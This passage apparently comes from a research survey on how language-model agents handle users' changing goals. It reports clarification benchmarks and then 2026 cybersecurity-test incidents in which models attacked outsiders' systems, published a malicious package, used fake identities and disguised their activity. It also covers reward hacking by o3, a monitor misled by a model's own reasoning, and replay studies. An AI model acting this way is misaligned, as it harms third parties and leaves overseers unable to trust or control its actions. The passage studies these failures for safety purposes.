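Another language model judged that the agents failed to respond suitably to almost a third of the revisions. The low rates of complete success are harder to interpret, because each task has about seven requirements, and a requirement counts as unmet if the agent never reaches the stage at which the user would have mentioned it. Giving requirements during the task also had mixed effects on performance, so some of the difficulty probably comes from the web tasks themselves.

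DynaRev also reports a test relevant to the gap StateForge left. Rewriting the instruction to include the changes, without resetting the browser, improved the agents' results and efficiency. Resetting the browser made the results worse. This suggests that an agent should get an up-to-date statement of the task without losing the work it has done.

Later messages can also help a great deal when the goal stays the same. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents fix software bugs for a simulated developer who may begin with a vague complaint or blame the wrong part of the program. Claude Fable 5.1 fixed the most bugs after one message, 31.9%. By the eighth message GPT-6-Astra was ahead with 81.9%, and Claude Opus 5 led at most points in between. The developer's goal never changed, so these results show how well agents use hints and corrections, but not whether they can abandon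 a goal.

### Changes the user doesn't mention

So far the user has announced every change, but people also change their minds without saying so, or express the change badly. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, built Drift-Bench++ to combine the two problems. Each task starts with a request that states the user's real goal imperfectly, for example by leaving out a requirement, assuming something false or using vague wording. The researchers ran each task with both the real goal and the stated one, and kept the request only if its fault had the expected effect on the outcome.

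The user also has limited patience. Each question from the agent uses some of it, and each proposal the user rejects uses more. When too little is left for another question, the agent has to act on what it has learned.

The user's goal may change during the conversation without the user saying so, either because the user loses patience or because the agent's question makes them think again. An office user who is asked "Milk with your coffee?" might realise that they would prefer tea, yet answer only the question about milk. This is a mild form of preference influence, since the agent's question prompts the change. The benchmark limits the number of possible changes per task, so an agent that asks more questions doesn't face more changes.

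The main tests used DeepSeek V4 Pro in a simulated online shop and in customer service for a retailer and an airline. The table compares an agent that never asked questions with one that used a basic method of asking.

| Measure | Online shop | Retailer | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved without asking | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Tasks solved with questions | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Solved after a change, without asking | 45.9% | 33.3% | 28.7% |
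| Solved after a change, with questions | 48.8% | 56.1% | 40.8% |

Asking helped much more in customer service, where the agent changes orders and bookings, than in the shop. The best methods in the three settings solved only 58.0%, 71.6% and 59.5% of tasks. Asking poorly can be worse than not asking, and one published method solved 45.6% of the shop tasks.

In the shop, around half of the attempts failed after a change, but pursuing the old goal was not the most common way to fail. The rate of failures that still matched a superseded goal was 9.7% without questions and 8.4% with them. Many agents presumably abandoned the old goal, or never knew it properly, without finding the new one. Successful agents also took about twice as long to adapt to a change if they asked questions.

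These ideas were checked against 16,596 sessions with a commercial agent, collected over ten weeks. Among the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user wanted and what the agent understood. Sessions with a mismatch needed more tool calls and received lower ratings. The 23.7% includes unclear requests as well as changes of mind, so it doesn't measure how often users change their goals.

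*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examines agent failures that users reported online. In 13.0% of reports, an agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 11.5% it departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. Only 0.5% concerned an agent that failed to adapt as circumstances changed. A case where an agent ignored a user's change of mind could fall into any of these categories.

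### When agents ask

The planner that compared 10 points for the right drink with 1 point for the extra step had an exact reason to ask a question. A language-model agent usually makes no such calculation, so whether it asks depends on its training, its instructions and the text it is given. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), earlier tests of ten language models found that they asked too few questions, and that this got worse as conversations went on. When a tool needed details that were missing, agents also tended to make them up instead of asking. The decline in longer conversations is a concern because users have had more time to change their minds, so agents may have more need to ask.

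Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask for clarification either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They therefore trained models with two rewards. The first measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate model gives to the correct answer, which favours questions like "Tea or coffee?" over "Could you tell me more?" The second depends on whether the request was really ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The method needs training examples labelled with both the correct answer and whether the request was clear.

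*CLEAT* (2026) describes another training method, which produced an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague requests. In 84% of cases across vague and clear requests, the agent correctly decided whether to ask. Both kinds of training concern requests that are unclear when they arrive. "Bring me a coffee" is clear, so an agent that has learned to spot vague wording has no reason to question it an hour later, even if the user now wants tea.

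The software that supplies a model's tools and manages its context also affects how an agent handles unclear requests. *AM-Bench* (2026) adapted 48 tasks by removing information or making it ambiguous, then ran them with different combinations of model and software. The same change of software could raise one model's success rate and lower another's, so testing a model alone may not reliably show how the finished agent will handle such requests.

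Some agents that "defer" when they are unsure don't consult the user. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs on a small, cheap model and passes a decision to a larger one when the small model's uncertainty is high. Passing on about 15% of decisions was enough to match the larger model's results. This helps when the agent lacks the skill to do the task. But if a user who asked for coffee no longer wants it and hasn't said so, the larger model receives the same request, with no information about the change.

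## Agents that carried on despite signs of harm: the 2026 cybersecurity tests

Planners can fail even when they have the information they need. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, language-model agents attacked the systems of people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests. The agents had plenty of evidence that the systems belonged to outsiders, and some described it correctly when researchers asked. The coffee robot has similar evidence when its user asks for tea, but its reward function gives that evidence no weight. A language model has no written reward function to inspect, so researchers replayed the tests with parts changed to find out what the agents were responding to.

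### Four tests connected to the internet by mistake

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents involving its Claude models. In each, the prompt said the agent was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

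- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. Its written reasoning described the company's website as real, but it went on to download user records and delete an account.
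- An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down after 24 hours. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into a machine belonging to a third party.

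### How much the false instruction explains

An agent whose prompt rules out internet access has some reason to treat a familiar website as a copy. The prompts also didn't say which systems the agent was allowed to attack. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September, the company had changed its mind and regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed.

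One reason was a comparison between Mythos 5 during the incident and fresh copies of the same model. The copies saw each piece of output from the run on its own and judged that 79% of it came from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled only 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and didn't address the question for the rest. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the copies didn't see the earlier context, which included the false statement about the internet.

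The model's answers at different points in the run are harder to excuse. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. The false statement can't explain this change because it had been in the prompt all along.

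Anthropic also replayed moments from the runs after editing what the models had seen.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Replays with actions outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
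| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

With the added signs, Mythos 5 said in 88% of those replays that the target might be real, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the exercise just as often. A planner with a fixed reward for the flag would also have kept acting outside the exercise, but it would have ignored the line about the public internet too. That line stopped Mythos 5 from using the original route, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 therefore wasn't completely indifferent to whether its target was real.

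Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew the company was real but assumed the organisers had arranged access to it. It changed its behaviour in response to evidence about permission, but not in response to further evidence that the company existed.

### A test with the internet switched on deliberately

A separate incident did not involve the false statement about internet access. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

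In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains the project into accepting it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that the code-hosting site GitHub was "genuinely real", but the model apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the test.

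Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in the four earlier incidents. This time, when challenged, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

The test's design also contributed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that AISI hadn't told the models to stay off the internet. An agent could reasonably have inferred that it was allowed to look things up online, but it is much harder to infer permission to deceive a stranger.

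### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known more. When a transcript grows too long for a model to read at once, software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The AISI researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real.

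From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another language model simulating the outside world's responses, or asked the original model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16, it continued the attack, or at least prepared to, in all 25 replays. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25. As in the shutdown tests, an explicit instruction worked much better than information from which the model could have inferred it, but it wasn't completely reliable.

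Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where, when asked, they said that continuing would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent in the others.

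### Newer models

The same researchers built 100 simulated exercises to see whether the incident was a one-off, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic ran its own simulated exercises and counted runs with any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or deceiving someone.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
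|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested |

Both sets of tests show a large improvement after Mythos 5, but they give very different rates of remaining bad behaviour. The rate for Mythos 5.1 is near zero in one column and a third in the other. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, and the language model that ran its exercises tried to provoke misconduct, so Anthropic's figures probably overstate how often misconduct would occur in a fixed test.

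The improvement might also come partly from recognising the test. In the AISI exercises, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of alignment in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that better alignment explains the lower rates. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might behave better with real targets than it did in the tests, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the responses from its tools were fabricated. Its attacks were still outside the scope of its instructions.

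Models that didn't attack gave different reasons. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so its score of 0% might rise if an attack were easier.

### Why a correct judgement might not change the action

The coffee robot never judges that its conduct departs from what people want. The replays show that a model can make that judgement and still continue, though it is less clear whether the models had made it while they were working. In the AISI replays, between 11% and 57% of the runs that continued the attack, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

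The models may have sincerely doubted that the setting was real. If so, better evidence should have reduced the attacks, and sufficiently clear evidence should have ended them. The internal research model's behavior fits this explanation fairly well. When Anthropic edited the model's reasoning to start with a statement that the environment was real, the model backed down every time, compared with 5.5% of the time without edits. Mythos 5's behavior fits less well, because strong hints changed what it said but not what it did.

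Doubt about whether the target is real also isn't enough to justify continuing. Suppose capturing the flag earns 1 point and harming a stranger loses 20. A 10% chance that the stranger is real means an expected loss of 2 points, which is more than the flag is worth, so the agent should stop or find out more. Mythos 5 sometimes gave figures like 10% when asked, yet during the incident it never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

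Another explanation is that training rewarded finishing the task, which made the models favour any conclusion that let them continue. If so, their errors should lean towards continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, all of which concluded that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which is common among real programmers, and the 2026 date, which was correct.

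If pressure to finish was the cause, an acceptable way to give up should also help. Anthropic offered the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. In replays from the point where it lost its target, the model used the command within four turns every time. The early Opus 4.6's repeated attempts to quit also support this explanation.

The evidence from training is mixed. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more common as training went on, and the company couldn't identify a single root cause. It did find that Mythos 5's training was unusual in leaving out deliberately impossible tasks, where only admitting failure earned a reward. An earlier version had practised on such tasks, but Anthropic released a version that hadn't, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls that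 decision a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a half-trained version of the model further training with more of these tasks, and its score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 out of 10 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

The questions themselves might instead explain the gap between the model's words and actions. Asking "Would this harm a real person?" directs the model's attention to something it may not have been considering, and the wording can change the answer. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and 27% when the question said that operators wouldn't read the reply. But lack of attention doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because raising the issue during the task didn't reliably stop the model. In another experiment, a reminder to stay within scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read,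 but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. When researchers asked why it was continuing after it had admitted a risk of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time.

Pressure to finish explains the most about Mythos 5's behavior, particularly its one-sided arguments and withdrawn admissions. The fading reminder suggests that attention matters too. Neither explanation requires the model to have known the truth and concealed it. Anthropic looked for such concealment with tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. The tools found an internal signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described it as simulated. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations.

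### Models that admit to gaming a task

METR, a group that tests AI models, described a similar gap in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), and doubt about whether a stranger is real can't explain this one. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, it found the answer the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times.

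The proxy here was the score, which was meant to measure the program's speed, and o3 raised it without writing a fast program. In the cybersecurity tests, the flag was meant to show that the agent could break into the practice system, and an agent that reached it through a stranger's computer would not have shown that. METR's result favours the explanation based on task pressure, but METR asked its question after the work, so the result doesn't show that o3 considered the user's intentions while it was cheating. Newer models still have this problem. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cybersecurity skills.

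### What developers have changed

AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests. Anthropic has added impossible exercises to its pre-release testing, removed or repaired many of the flawed training tasks, and introduced monitors that halt a run if a model probes the boundary of its test environment. These measures don't depend on the model acting on its own judgement.

Some monitors do depend on the agent's reasoning, however. An existing Anthropic monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident. The model's faulty claims about a simulation, which had kept it going, also led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages and actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

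OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) puts faithfulness to human intent first among models' aims and treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of that intent. For a capture-the-flag exercise, this is better guidance than "get the flag", because the people who set the exercise plainly don't want the agent to harm strangers. It also gives an agent a reason to question an instruction that rests on a false statement. But Mythos 5 could often say what was out of scope, so a better description of the goal helps only if training also makes the model act on it.

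There is some evidence that training on written principles can do this. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained o3 to consult a short set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking restrictions, before it acted. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised tests more often, and this recognition reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use. The study tested rules written for that purpose, not the Model Spec. To measure the effect of the October revision, OpenAI would need to train otherwise identical models on the old and new versions and compare their actions on long tasks, since their answers to questions could improve without their actions changing.
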